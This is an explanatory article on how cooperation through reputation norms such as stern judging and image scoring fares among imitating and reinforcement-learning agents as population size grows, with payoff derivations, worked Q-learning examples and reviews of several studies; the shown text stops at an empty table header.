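# How cooperation through learned reputation norms changes with population size

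## Reputation games, social norms and learning agents

Indirect reciprocity is cooperation based on reputation. An agent helps others according to their reputations, and third parties later help it because of its own. Biologists and economists developed the idea to explain why people help strangers they may never meet again. Computer scientists have since asked whether it also works among artificial agents that learn by trial and error. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (Anastassacos, García and colleagues, 2021) reports early experiments on this question.

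When ten agents pair up at random, an agent meets any given partner about once in nine encounters, so two agents can still reward or punish each other directly. With fifty agents, they meet about once in 49 encounters. Reputation should make up for these rarer meetings, because a rating is as useful to a stranger as to an old acquaintance. Group size should then hardly affect cooperation, but this is less clear for agents that have to learn everything from their own rewards.

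### The donation game and the prisoner's dilemma

The basic model is the donation game, in which a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b (b > c > 0). The donor cooperates by paying the cost and defects by refusing. With b = 5 and c = 1, a common choice in this literature, each act of cooperation creates a net gain of 4, but the donor loses 1 and gets nothing back from the act itself.

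Several experiments let both agents act as donors at the same moment. This two-sided version is a prisoner's dilemma, and the agent's own payoffs are these:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 4 | −1 |
| **Agent defects** | 5 | 0 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent's payoff is exactly 1 higher if it defects. Defection is therefore the better choice for each agent in a single encounter that nobody observes, but if both defect, each gets 0 instead of the 4 they would each get if both cooperated.

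The one-sided game has the same incentives but is a little harder to learn from. A donor can only lose payoff and a recipient can only gain it, so any reward for helping comes later, when the donor has become a recipient. Smit and Santos (2024) use this version in *Learning Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games with Indirect Reciprocity* and note that the delay makes learning slightly less consistent.

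Reputation changes an agent's incentives because it follows the agent to its next partner. If all the other agents are discriminators, they cooperate with partners in good standing and defect against the rest. An agent that defects on a good partner then gains 1 immediately but loses the 5 it would have received from its next partner, who sees its bad reputation. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), a study of language-model agents, reports that an agent running on DeepSeek-V3.1 chose to cooperate after reasoning the same way that defection would gain it 1 at once, but the bad reputation would then cut what it received from 5 to 0 per round.

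### Writing a social norm as four bits

Somebody has to decide which acts earn a good reputation. A social norm is the rule that does this: it turns an observed action, and usually the recipient's reputation, into a new reputation for the actor. It is separate from the action rule, which settles whether an agent cooperates given its partner's reputation. With two possible reputations there are four such action rules: always cooperate, always defect, discriminate, and the "paradoxical" reverse of discriminating, which is to help only partners rated bad. (If agents also look at their own reputation, the number of action rules rises to 16.)

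Researchers sort norms by how much information they use. A first-order norm depends only on what the donor did. A second-order norm also depends on the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own previous reputation. Each extra piece of information doubles the number of situations to judge, so there are 4 norms of the first order, 16 of the second and 256 of the third.

For a second-order norm there are just four situations, and the norm is a list of four verdicts, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. Four of the sixteen have names that recur throughout the field. They appear here in the bit order that both Anastassacos and colleagues and Smit and Santos use:

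| Norm | Refuses a bad partner | Refuses a good partner | Helps a bad partner | Helps a good partner | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0011 |
| Stern judging | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1001 |
| Simple standing | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1011 |
| Shunning | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0001 |

Under all four norms, helping a good partner earns a good reputation and refusing earns a bad one. The norms differ only in how they assess behaviour towards bad partners, which *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* identifies as the hard part of any assessment. Helping a bad partner can be judged good or bad, and so can refusing, which gives four possible combinations, and the four norms cover them all.

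Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed image scoring, a first-order norm that ignores the recipient's reputation. It therefore cannot distinguish punishment from exploitation, so a discriminator that refuses to help a known defector looks like a defector too. Later theoretical work, which *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* reviews, found that cooperation under image scoring is unstable once agents make mistakes, such as failing to give help they intended to give.

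Shunning, by contrast, is too strict. An agent that meets a bad partner gets a bad reputation whatever it does, so bad reputations accumulate. In *Social Norms of Cooperation in Small-Scale Societies*, Santos, Santos and Pacheco (2016) calculated that most agents in a population of 50 discriminators would be in bad standing under this norm. Discriminators do not help agents in bad standing. Simple standing is lenient and gives a good reputation to anyone who helps, even someone who helps defectors. Unconditional helpers can therefore spread unnoticed, and defectors exploit them.

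Under stern judging, every encounter has one good move and one bad one, and a single good move is enough to restore a lost reputation. Pacheco, Santos and Chalub (2006) named the norm in *Stern-Judging* after simulating 64 tribes of 64 individuals each. Individuals copied successful strategies within their tribe, and the norms of victorious tribes replaced those of defeated ones. The simulation allowed all 256 third-order norms but still settled on stern judging, which is second-order. The economist Michihiro Kandori had described a similar norm earlier.

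In a separate search, Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa covered all norms up to the third order, paired with action rules. Eight pairs, now known as the leading eight, keep cooperation nearly complete and resist any rare alternative strategy. Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase (2025), in *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise*, list what the eight have in common. Good donors help good recipients and stay good. A donor who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad, but a good donor may refuse a bad recipient without penalty. A bad donor can become good again by helping a good recipient. Of the eight, only stern judging and simple standing are second-order norms. According to *The evolution of conditional moral assessment in indirect reciprocity* (2016), shunning is not one of the eight because the cooperation it reaches at equilibrium is too low.

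### Three encounters under stern judging

Suppose an agent with a good reputation plays the two-sided game in a population made up mostly of discriminators. If it defects against a good partner in its first encounter, it earns 5 instead of 4, but its reputation turns bad.

Its second partner is in good standing and refuses to help it. If the agent cooperates anyway, it earns −1 but regains its good reputation, because it has helped a good partner. The second partner also stays good, because refusing a bad agent is the right move under this norm. The third partner is a habitual defector with a bad reputation. Both defect and earn 0, and the agent stays good.

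The agent's total is 4. Had it cooperated in the first encounter, it would have earned 4, then 4, then 0, for a total of 8. The one defection therefore gained it 1 and lost it 5. The order of partners matters a little. If the habitual defector had come second, the agent could have restored its reputation by refusing to cooperate with it, without reducing its own payoff, but such luck is rare in a population where most agents are good.

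Under image scoring, the second partner would instead have lost its good reputation for turning away a defector, and the agent would have lost its own in the third encounter. The next discriminator to meet either of them would then have refused to cooperate and earned a bad reputation for refusing.

### Why universal defection stays stable

Agents are in equilibrium when none of them can do better by changing only its own behaviour. Evolutionary stability is stricter, because it requires that once everybody uses a strategy, any small minority that switches to another earns less than the majority.

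Glynatsi and colleagues reduce the test to one quantity, v, the long-run payoff advantage of having a good rather than a bad reputation. If a norm assigns a good reputation for cooperating in some situation and a bad one for defecting, and nobody makes mistakes, then cooperating there is the best reply when v > c. Among discriminators under a second-order norm, v equals b. In the one-sided game, an agent is equally likely to be donor or recipient, and its reputation lasts until it next acts as donor. On average it is a recipient once in that time, so a good reputation is worth one benefit. Cooperation is then stable whenever b > c.

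Errors raise the b/c ratio needed for stern judging to be stable, though not by much. If observers assign the wrong reputation with probability μ and make no other mistakes, stern judging is stable as long as b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ). At b/c = 5, μ can be anything below 0.4. This result assumes an infinitely large population in which everybody shares the same ratings, but it suggests that a cooperative population, once it exists, is fairly robust.

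Universal defection also passes the same test under every norm. If all agents defect regardless of reputation, a good reputation brings no benefit (v = 0), so it isn't worth giving up any payoff to earn one. Under stern judging, for example, a defector becomes good when it refuses a bad partner and bad when it refuses a good one, so about half of the defectors have a good reputation at any moment. A lone discriminator would cooperate with that half, lose 1 each time, and never receive the 5. It would average −0.5 per encounter in the two-sided game, while agents defecting on one another get 0.

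Anastassacos and colleagues compare the result to a stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. Working together is the best choice if the others do too, and the worst if they don't. Reputation turns a game with one outcome, mutual defection, into one with at least two.

Agents learning to cooperate must also agree on what "good" and "bad" mean, because these start out as labels without a fixed meaning. Santos and colleagues point out that under stern judging, a population of paradoxical discriminators, who help agents rated bad, cooperates just as well as one of discriminators. Helping a bad agent earns them a bad rating, so they go on helping one another. Either reading of the labels works if everybody shares it, but a population split between the two does badly.

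### How a Q-learner updates its estimates

Most of the learning agents in this literature use Q-learning, a method by which an agent estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation from its own rewards. The agent keeps a table of values Q(s, a), where s is the situation it observes and a is the action. After every encounter it adjusts one entry:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

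Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and the "max" term is the value of the best action there. The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to a reward one step later. In *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026) describe the new value as a mixture of past experience, present reward and expected future.

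Suppose an agent observes both its own reputation and its partner's, with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9. Both reputations are good, and the entries for cooperating and defecting in this state are both 10. The agent cooperates, earns 4 and keeps its good reputation, and its next partner also has a good reputation. The bracketed term is 4 + 0.9 × 10 − 10 = 3, so the entry for cooperating rises by 0.1 × 3, to 10.3.

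Suppose the agent had defected instead. It earns 5 but enters the next encounter with a bad reputation, and its best action there has a value of, say, only 5. The bracket becomes 5 + 0.9 × 5 − 10 = −0.5, and the entry for defecting falls to 9.95, even though defection brought the larger immediate reward.

The example depends on what the agent can see. If it observes only its partner's reputation, the next situation looks the same whether it has just cooperated or defected, so the "max" term does not reflect the damage to its own reputation. Smit and Santos link an action to its consequences differently. In their approach, a recipient attributes any donation, or the lack of one, to its own most recent action as a donor.

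Agents also need to try actions that currently look inferior. They usually do this by picking the best-valued action most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε. At ε = 0.1, an agent that has settled on defection still cooperates in about one encounter in twenty, which gives it little evidence about cooperation, particularly when its partners are defecting too. García and Traulsen (2025), in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation*, note that standard reinforcement learning assumes an environment with fixed rules, which typically fails when many agents learn at once. Because an agent's partners are also learning, an estimate that was accurate when the agent formed it can be wrong a few hundred encounters later.

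### Copying others, and learning the norm itself

The older theory of indirect reciprocity mostly uses evolutionary models, in which agents learn by imitation. An agent compares its payoff with another's and tends to copy the strategy that earns more, while occasional random mutations introduce new strategies. An imitator can therefore copy the discriminator's entire rule from a successful neighbour, whereas a Q-learner can't see other agents' payoffs or strategies and has to learn the same rule one entry at a time.

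Neither imitation nor reinforcement learning fully describes how people behave. Zheng and colleagues cite behavioural experiments in which imitation accounted for about 62% of strategic choices, leaving up to 38% unexplained. The choice of model matters a good deal for artificial agents, since Anastassacos and colleagues found far less cooperation among Q-learners than imitation models predict at the same population size. Imitation models therefore give a useful benchmark for learning agents, but they are a poor substitute for simulating those agents directly.

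Experiments also differ in what the agents must learn. In the easier version, a central party rates agents using a given norm, such as stern judging, and the agents learn only how to act on the ratings. In the harder version, each agent also learns how to rate others. With the 16 action rules and 16 second-order norms that Anastassacos and colleagues consider, this increases the number of possible strategies for each agent from 16 to 256. Agents also get no direct reward for judging well, since a careful rating benefits whoever meets the rated agent next, usually someone other than the rater.

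Reputations can be public, with one rating of each agent that everyone shares, or private, with each observer forming its own opinion. Fifty agents need only fifty public ratings, but if each privately rates every other, there are 2,450 opinions that can conflict, compared with 90 in a group of ten. These conflicts are harmful under a norm like stern judging. If an agent refuses to help a partner it considers bad, an onlooker who considers that partner good lowers its opinion of the agent. The onlooker's own refusal to help the agent may then look unjustified to a third. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* (Kawakatsu, Michel-Mata and colleagues, 2024) describes how such disagreements can erode reputations until cooperation collapses. It also examines a middle case, in which members of a group agree with one another but different groups may not.

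Population size, N, can therefore matter in two separate ways. It can affect whether cooperation is stable, meaning that none of N agents who already cooperate through reputations would gain by deviating. For reward-driven learners, this depends partly on how much they value the future, as Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*. Population size can also affect whether N learners who start from arbitrary behaviour reach cooperation at all or end up in the defecting equilibrium, which is always available. García and Traulsen write that evolutionary stability is "silent about the path to get there", so knowing whether cooperation is stable does not settle whether learners will reach it.

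## How a larger population changes stability and learning

An agent that defects on a good partner immediately saves the cost c but may lose the benefit b in its next encounter. Geng and colleagues derive the exact condition under which this possible loss deters a Q-learner from defecting, and the condition does not include population size. Size can still matter because it affects how long an agent waits for its next encounter, how much experience it gathers, how noisy its estimates are, and how hard it is to connect a reward with the act that earned it.

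### When discriminators are stable

In Geng and colleagues' model, two randomly drawn agents play the two-sided donation game at each time step. Each sees the other's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes that it is good. Under image scoring, discriminators are stable if and only if

$$\gamma q > \frac{c}{b}$$

When every agent has a good reputation and cooperates, each agent earns b − c per encounter, or (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total after discounting. An agent that defects once earns c more in that encounter but enters the next one with a bad reputation. Its next partner sees this with probability q and refuses to help, so the agent expects to lose qb, discounted by γ because the loss comes one encounter later. If the agent cooperates in the second encounter, its reputation is good again by the third, and its later earnings are unchanged. By defecting once, the agent therefore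 gains c and loses an expected γqb.

An agent whose reputation is already bad faces the same comparison, since each further defection saves c and keeps its reputation bad for one more encounter. With b = 5 and c = 1, c/b is 0.2. If agents see nine reputations in ten, any discount factor above about 0.22 is enough, so even quite short-sighted agents meet this condition.

"Stable" here means that small disturbances to the agents' Q-tables die out. Geng and colleagues prove that this happens if the prescribed action has a strictly higher long-run value than the alternative in every situation. The proof assumes a small learning rate and covers only the average change in the Q-value estimates, not their random fluctuations.

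The derivation also rests on strong assumptions. All the other agents are in good standing and never explore. Ratings are public, so the next partner knows as much as the last one did. Most importantly, agents can choose what to do only when they meet a good partner, and must defect against a bad one.

The result depends heavily on that restriction. Image scoring rewards help given to anyone, so an agent that was free to choose could give up c now to keep a reputation worth γqb, whether its partner was good or bad. Whenever the condition holds, helping a bad partner would also be worthwhile, and the discriminator's refusal would be a mistake. The condition shows that agents who must refuse bad partners will learn to keep helping good ones, but it does not remove the instability that earlier theory found in image scoring.

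The result for the leading eight is stronger, because these agents choose freely in every situation. Geng and colleagues find that when agents always see reputations (q = 1) and hardly ever explore, all eight are stable if and only if γ > c/b. Under these norms, a good agent can refuse a bad partner without losing its reputation, so it has no reason to help that partner. The values in the Q-tables change continuously as q approaches 1, so the result also holds if agents occasionally miss a reputation, though the proof doesn't establish how often this can happen.

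Geng and colleagues also simulated 100 agents under image scoring, with b = 5, c = 1, q = 0.9 and γ = 0.999, and averaged over 100 runs. The agents learned to discriminate even though their Q-tables initially favoured defection everywhere. Learners can therefore find this equilibrium in a fairly large population, but two features of the setup made this easier. First, agents had to refuse bad partners, so a bad reputation carried a penalty from the first step. Second, the exploration rate ε fell gradually from 1 to 0.01. While it explores, an agent that prefers defection still helps a good partner with probability ε/2, which makes a good reputation worth qbε/2. With these parameters, the discounted value of that reputation exceeds the cost of helping when ε is above about 0.44. Early in each run, cooperating with good partners was therefore the better choice even if everybody else still preferred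 to defect.

N does not appear in the condition, partly because of the assumption that everyone else keeps a good reputation and partly because of how time is counted in the model. Under image scoring, that assumption can fail because one bad reputation can set off a chain of refusals. In a group of ten, the chain can soon return to the agent that started it, but in a group of 500 it rarely will.

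### Waiting for the next encounter

Geng and colleagues' derivation applies the discount factor γ once per encounter, however long an agent waits between encounters. If γ applies to every time step, including those in which the agent does not play, a larger population makes the future count for less. Geng and colleagues do not make this calculation, but it follows from their condition with one small change.

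Suppose an agent has the same chance, 1/m, of playing at each step, so that it waits m steps on average. The weight it gives to its next encounter is the average of γᵗ over all possible waits t:

$$\gamma_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m}\left(1-\frac{1}{m}\right)^{t-1}\gamma^{t} = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + m(1-\gamma)}$$

This effective discount takes the place of γ in the stability condition. If one random pair plays at each step, an agent belongs to that pair with probability 2/N, so m = N/2. In the one-sided game, a bad reputation costs nothing until the agent is a recipient, and the agent may repair it by donating before that happens. Allowing for both possibilities gives the same formula with m = N. For γ = 0.99, the results are as follows:

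| Population size (N) | Average wait for an encounter | Effective discount, two-sided game | Effective discount, one-sided game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 steps | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 60 | 30 steps | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 500 | 250 steps | 0.28 | 0.17 |

If agents always see reputations, the effective discount has to exceed c/b. With b = 5 and c = 1, this threshold is 0.2. In the two-sided game, all three populations are above it, although the population of 500 is only narrowly so. In the one-sided game, the population of 500 does not exceed it. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold rises to 0.5, and the population of 500 does not exceed it in either game.

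The largest population in which cooperation is stable depends heavily on the discount factor γ. In the two-sided game with γ = 0.99, cooperation is stable in populations of up to about 790 agents when c/b = 0.2, and up to about 200 when c/b = 0.5. With γ = 0.9, these limits fall to about 70 and 18. At that discount factor, an agent that waits 30 steps on average for its next encounter gives that encounter an expected weight of only 0.23.

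None of this applies if discounting occurs only at the steps when an agent plays. Then m = 1 at every population size, the effective discount equals γ, and Geng and colleagues' condition holds as written. The same is true if all the agents pair up at every step, playing N/2 games at once. Two simulations with the same N and γ can therefore differ in whether cooperation is stable, only because one of them also discounts the steps when an agent is idle.

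If γ is the chance that an agent is still active at the next moment, idle steps should count, because the agent may become inactive while it waits. If γ is only a parameter of the learning algorithm, there is no particular reason to count them. In either case, waiting weakens direct reciprocity more than it weakens reputation, because direct reciprocity depends on meeting the same partner again, and the average wait for one particular partner is N − 1 times as long as the wait for any partner.

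### Fewer chances to learn

Each agent also gets less experience per episode in a larger population. If an episode consists of 200 encounters, each between two randomly chosen agents, then an agent in a population of N plays 400/N times on average, which is 40 times in a group of ten and 8 times in a group of fifty.

When the group grows from 10 to 50 agents, each agent's experience falls by a factor of 5, but encounters per pair fall by a factor of 27. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and each pair meets 4.4 times per episode on average. Fifty agents form 1,225 pairs, and each pair meets 0.16 times per episode, or about once every six episodes.

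Exploration makes the shortage worse. At ε = 0.1, an agent in the group of ten tries the action it currently considers inferior only twice per episode on average. In the group of fifty, the average falls to 0.4, and in about two episodes out of three the agent never tries that action. The agent's limited evidence also has to cover several situations, since a table for two reputations and two actions has eight entries.

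A longer episode can restore either the number of plays per agent or the number of meetings per pair, but not both. With 1,000 encounters, each of the fifty agents again plays 40 times, but a pair still meets less than once on average. Matching the 4.4 meetings per pair would take about 5,400 encounters, and each agent would then play about 218 times. The right comparison depends on what the agents need to learn. If they share public ratings, plays per agent matter, because a reputation summarises what everyone else has done. If they form opinions from their own dealings, they need enough meetings per pair, and having too few also leaves more room for their opinions to diverge.

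When each agent has less experience per episode, agents also change more slowly. Learning in the larger group may then take more episodes but reach the same outcome. The outcome changes if another part of the experiment follows a fixed schedule, for example if the exploration rate falls or the run stops after a set number of episodes. If that schedule stays the same as N grows, measured cooperation can be lower at large N simply because the agents have not finished learning.

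Patience also makes learning harder. In the simulation with a discount factor of γ = 0.999, a lifetime of cooperation has a discounted value of 4,000, and by Geng and colleagues' formulas a single defection lowers it by only 3.5. With γ = 0.9, the figures are 40 and about 3. A high discount factor makes stability easier to achieve, but the agent must then detect a difference of less than 0.1% between two estimates, one of which it may rarely update.

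Rarely updated estimates can also produce cooperation that has nothing to do with reputation. Geng and colleagues analysed two identical Q-learners playing a donation game without reputations, where mutual defection is the only true equilibrium. The learners can cooperate most of the time if both start with optimistic estimates and explore little enough (ε < 1 − √(c/b), or about 0.55 for b = 5 and c = 1). While they cooperate, they seldom try defection, so their estimate of its value changes slowly. Once that estimate exceeds their estimate for cooperation, both switch to defecting, quickly learn that mutual defection yields little, and switch back. At ε = 0.1, the formula implies that the agents prefer cooperation more than 98% of the time.

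The cycle works because both agents turn to defection together. In a large group, an agent that switches to defection alone still meets cooperators and earns 5 from each, so its estimate of defection's value rises. This kind of cooperation is therefore probably more common in very small groups. An experiment that compares group sizes needs a control without reputations to rule it out. Starting the agents from defection, as Geng and colleagues did in their simulation of 100 agents, also helps to rule it out.

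### Noise and escape from defection

If both cooperation and defection are stable, learners that begin by defecting need some disturbance to move from defection to cooperation, and random errors in their estimates can provide it. Geng and colleagues' agents collect a batch of B encounters, average what they have learned about each table entry, and then update that entry once. For a fixed learning rate, the random fluctuations in these updates shrink in proportion to 1/√B, so quadrupling the batch size halves them.

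Two earlier papers reported related results. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009) compared learning with and without such sampling errors. Error-free learners settled on a fixed mix of strategies, while learners with finite batches kept fluctuating around it, with regular oscillations in some games. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (2011) found the same square-root relation and traced the noise to errors in how players sample their opponents' behaviour. These fluctuations keep pushing learners away from where they would otherwise settle, so noise can disturb cooperation as well as defection.

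Geng and colleagues studied how simulated learners escape defection in a stag hunt. Each agent gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and its partner gets 2. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria, as in the reputation game. The learners started from defection, and those with smaller batches moved to cooperation sooner.

A defector learns about cooperation only when it explores. It usually gets 0 for cooperating, but occasionally gets 4 because its partner happens to explore at the same time. A single coincidence like this in a small batch can make cooperation look better than defection, so the agent switches to cooperating, but large batches average the coincidences out and show how badly cooperation does among defectors.

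For rare exploration, Geng and colleagues derive the main term in the rate of each switch. Write R for the payoff of mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating alone and T for defecting alone. With learning rate α, each rate falls exponentially with the batch size, at a speed k that differs between the escape from defection and the return to it:

$$\text{rate} \approx e^{-kB/\alpha}, \qquad k_{\text{escape}} = \left(\frac{P-S}{R-S}\right)^{2}, \qquad k_{\text{return}} = \left(\frac{T-R}{T-P}\right)^{2}$$

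With α = 0.1 and the payoffs above, the exponent is −0.625B for the escape from defection and −40B for the return to it. Each additional encounter in the batch cuts the rate of escape nearly in half, while the return is so rare that it hardly matters. The rates differ this much because cooperation is the safer choice in this game against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With other payoffs, noise would favour defection.

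These formulas describe self-play in a two-player game. A single Q-learner plays against a copy of its own current policy, so when a lucky batch shifts it towards cooperation, its partner shifts too. In a population of fifty separate learners, an agent that switches to cooperation by chance is among 49 defectors, earns nothing by cooperating and will probably switch back. Enough agents would have to switch at about the same time to carry the group past its tipping point, and the two-player formulas do not give the rate at which that happens.

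The batch size B is also different from the population size N. Geng and colleagues note that their result resembles one from evolutionary models, where random fluctuations shrink as 1/√N, but the two effects can work in opposite directions. If learners update after a fixed number of encounters in the whole population, each agent in a larger group has a smaller batch. With 200 encounters between updates, the average batch falls from 40 in a group of ten to 8 in a group of fifty, and each agent's noise grows by a factor of about 2.2. If each agent instead updates after every encounter it has, B is 1 at any population size. Individual learners may therefore be noisier in a large population than in a small one, even as the population's average behaviour becomes steadier.

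### Connecting rewards with the acts that earned them

An agent in a reputation game also has to work out which of its acts led to a reward. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls this the influence attribution problem. Its agents play a one-sided game in which a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1, and the recipient then rates the donor on the same scale. The ratings have no fixed meaning at first.

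Lin and colleagues ran a sequence of three donations among untrained agents A, B and C, with a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1 per unit donated. First, A donated to C, and C rated A. Then B read A's rating and decided how much to donate to A, and A rated B. Finally, A read B's rating and decided how much to donate to B. A gave 0.503 to C, received 0.559 from B (worth 1.118 to A) and gave 0.500 to B, so its total payoff was 0.115.

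Suppose A becomes slightly more generous. It gives up more in its first donation. C then rates A differently, so B gives A a different amount. This changes A's rating of B, and therefore how much A gives B at the end. A single payoff of 0.115 combines all these effects, and A has to separate them to know whether generosity was worthwhile.

Ratings are harder to evaluate than donations because they bring the rater no direct reward. A's rating of B may change how C later treats B, then how B rates C, and eventually how A and C deal with each other. Such indirect effects can take many encounters to change A's own payoff, if they ever do.

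The number of routes by which a change in one agent's reputation can reach another's grows quickly with the population. With N agents, there are N − 2 routes through a single third party and (N − 2)(N − 3) through two different third parties. Going from three agents to thirty raises the first number from 1 to 28 and the second from 0 to 756. Each route will usually carry less influence in the larger group, so the learner has to pick out many weak effects from the same stream of rewards.

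Some learners, however, face only part of this problem. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners see their own public reputations and receive the full penalty for a defection in their next encounter, so they can learn to link the penalty to the defection. This is hardest for agents that can't see their own reputations or that also have to learn how to rate others.

### How the reciprocity gradient works

Most reinforcement learning estimates the value of an act from the rewards that follow it. The reciprocity gradient instead calculates how each reward would change if the agent's behaviour changed a little. To do this, the agent needs a model of how the other agents respond.

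For each opponent, the agent fits two small neural networks using only public observations of the opponent's behaviour. One predicts how much the opponent donates, and the other predicts how it rates donors. The agent then holds these networks fixed and replays the recorded sequence of encounters, using the networks to simulate its opponents' choices and its current policies to make its own. In this simulated episode, every donation and rating is a smooth function of earlier ones.

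The agent can then work backwards from its total payoff through the whole chain, using the same calculus that trains ordinary neural networks. A single backward pass adds up the effects along every route, so the agent doesn't have to list the routes. It adjusts its policies in the direction that raises its payoff, and after a number of adjustments it returns to the real opponents for new observations. Lin and colleagues checked the calculation on the three-agent example by slightly changing one parameter of A's network and running the episode again. The measured payoff changed by 0.0101 per unit change in the parameter, compared with a calculated 0.0100.

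Their main test also used three agents. One was the learner, one always defected, and the third cooperated more when its own reputation and its partner's were both high. To do well, the learner had to donate selectively and rate others in a way that encouraged the cooperator. With b = 10 and c = 1, the reference payoff for full cooperation in this group was 2.25 per interaction. The learner reached 2.225, or 99% of the reference, and learned selective policies for both donations and ratings in all 20 runs.

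For comparison, Lin and colleagues trained three standard algorithms, DPG, DDPG and TD3, which estimate the value of actions from sampled rewards. The algorithms reached between 69% and 80% of the reference, and in all ten runs of each, they learned constant policies that ignored reputations. The paper inconsistently describes these policies as near-zero cooperation in one place and unconditional cooperation in another.

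The comparison is a little unfair to the standard methods. Each evaluated actions using only the input to the network it was training. For donations, that input included the recipient's reputation but not the learner's own. This missing information may explain some of the gap, and a Q-learner that sees both reputations might do better.

Partners in this test could meet repeatedly within an episode. When Lin and colleagues allowed each ordered pair to meet only once, the learner's payoff fell from 98% of the reference to 80%. Its donations remained selective in six of seven runs, but its ratings became constant in all seven. The gradient that trains the ratings shrank to a fifth of its former size. This is probably the most informative result for larger populations, where repeated meetings are rare. Without them, an agent can still learn whom to help but gets very little feedback on how to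 rate others.

### Tests with up to 30 agents

In an appendix, Lin and colleagues repeated their tests with 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 agents. To keep the number of parameters manageable, the learner used one pair of models for all its opponents, with a short numerical code to identify each opponent. At first sight, population size made little difference.

When the learner chose only its donations and all its opponents used stern judging, it reached between 93% and 95% of the full-cooperation reference at every population size from 5 to 30, compared with about 58% with three agents. The task was easier in the larger groups because reputations settled at levels where unconditional cooperation was close to the best reply, and the learner cooperated with everyone. These results show that it found a good policy, but they give little evidence of whether it could discriminate by reputation in a large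 group.

In the test that combined donations and ratings, about half of the opponents were conditional cooperators and the rest always defected. The payoff was lowest (1.90) in the group of ten, which had four cooperators among nine opponents, and highest (2.32) in the group of twenty, which had ten among nineteen. With three agents, it was 2.22. Most of the variation comes from rounding, because an odd number of opponents cannot be split evenly. In the groups of 5, 15 and 25, where exactly half of the opponents were cooperators, the payoffs were 2.17, 2.19 and 2.19.

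Group size did matter when the learner controlled only its ratings. In this test, each cooperator based its behaviour on its own reputation, the average of the ratings from all its recipients. The learner supplied one of N − 1 ratings, so its share of that average fell from a half in a group of three to 1/29 in a group of thirty. Its payoff was 1.20 with three agents and between 0.58 and 0.96 in the larger groups. The payoff did not keep falling as the group grew from 5 to 30, which suggests that the learner's ratings already had little effect in a group of five and that the payoff then depended mainly on the mix of opponents.

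The design also removed two difficulties that a larger population normally brings. Every agent donated once to every other in each round, and an episode consisted of one or more complete rounds. An agent therefore played 4 times per round in a group of three and 58 times in a group of thirty, so its experience grew with the population. Every pair also met as often in large groups as in small ones. The appendix reports the best result from each run instead of the last, and gives no figures for the standard algorithms at these sizes.

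Above all, only one agent was learning. The other 29 followed fixed rules, so the experiment tests whether a newcomer can find a good reply to an established population, not whether thirty learners can establish cooperation among themselves. This difference matters to the method because the learner fits models of its opponents and then trains against those models for a while. If the opponents were learning too, the models would start going out of date as soon as the learner stopped updating them. A single shared model would also have a harder task, because in these tests it had to represent at most two kinds of opponent, however many there were of each.

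## Imitating agents in small populations

Most theory on indirect reciprocity assumes an infinitely large population, where luck plays no part in which strategies spread. Santos and colleagues designed their model for populations of 5 to 130 agents, a range that includes typical hunter-gatherer communities. All the agents can change their strategies, which they do by copying one another. Researchers who study reward-driven learners have since used this model as a benchmark.

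### How strategies spread by imitation

At each step, a random agent has the chance to help another in the one-sided donation game, with b = 5 and c = 1. Its strategy is to always help, always refuse, discriminate, or do the reverse of discriminating. A bystander then judges the donor by the population's shared norm, and everybody learns the verdict. Agents fail to deliver 8% of the help they intend to give. Bystanders assign the wrong reputation 1% of the time, and donors and bystanders each misread a recipient's reputation 1% of the time.

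Once reputations have settled into a stable pattern, each strategy has an average payoff f. An agent A then picks another agent B at random and copies its strategy with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

Santos and colleagues set β, the strength of selection, to 1. Agent A then copies agent B 73% of the time if B earns 1 more than A, 50% if they earn the same, and 27% if B earns 1 less. Worse strategies can therefore spread by luck, particularly in a small population.

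Occasionally an agent adopts a random strategy instead of copying. The main calculation assumes that this is very rare, so that each new strategy either takes over the population or dies out before another appears. The chance that a single newcomer takes over is

$$\rho = \left(1+\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\prod_{j=1}^{i}e^{-\beta\,\Delta f(j)}\right)^{-1}$$

where Δf(j) is the newcomers' payoff advantage when there are j of them. If they have no advantage, ρ is 1/N. These chances determine how much time the population spends with each strategy in the long run, and the cooperation rate is an average over that time.

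Suppose one defector appears among nine unconditional helpers. The defector can receive help from all nine, but each helper can receive it from only eight, because it can't help itself. The defector also avoids the cost of helping. Its payoff therefore exceeds a helper's by 0.92 × (c + b/(N − 1)), or 1.43, where c is the cost of helping, b is the benefit of being helped, N is the population size, and 0.92 is the share of intended help that arrives. Defection spreads to the whole population over 76% of the time, compared with 10% for a new strategy with no advantage. When one helper appears among nine defectors, helping spreads to the whole population about twice in a million attempts.

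### How cooperation changes with population size

In this model, population size has no effect on how much a population of discriminators cooperates. That depends only on the norm and the error rates. At the error rates above, Santos and colleagues' equations give these averages:

| Norm | Discriminators in good standing | Cooperation rate among discriminators |
|---|---|---|
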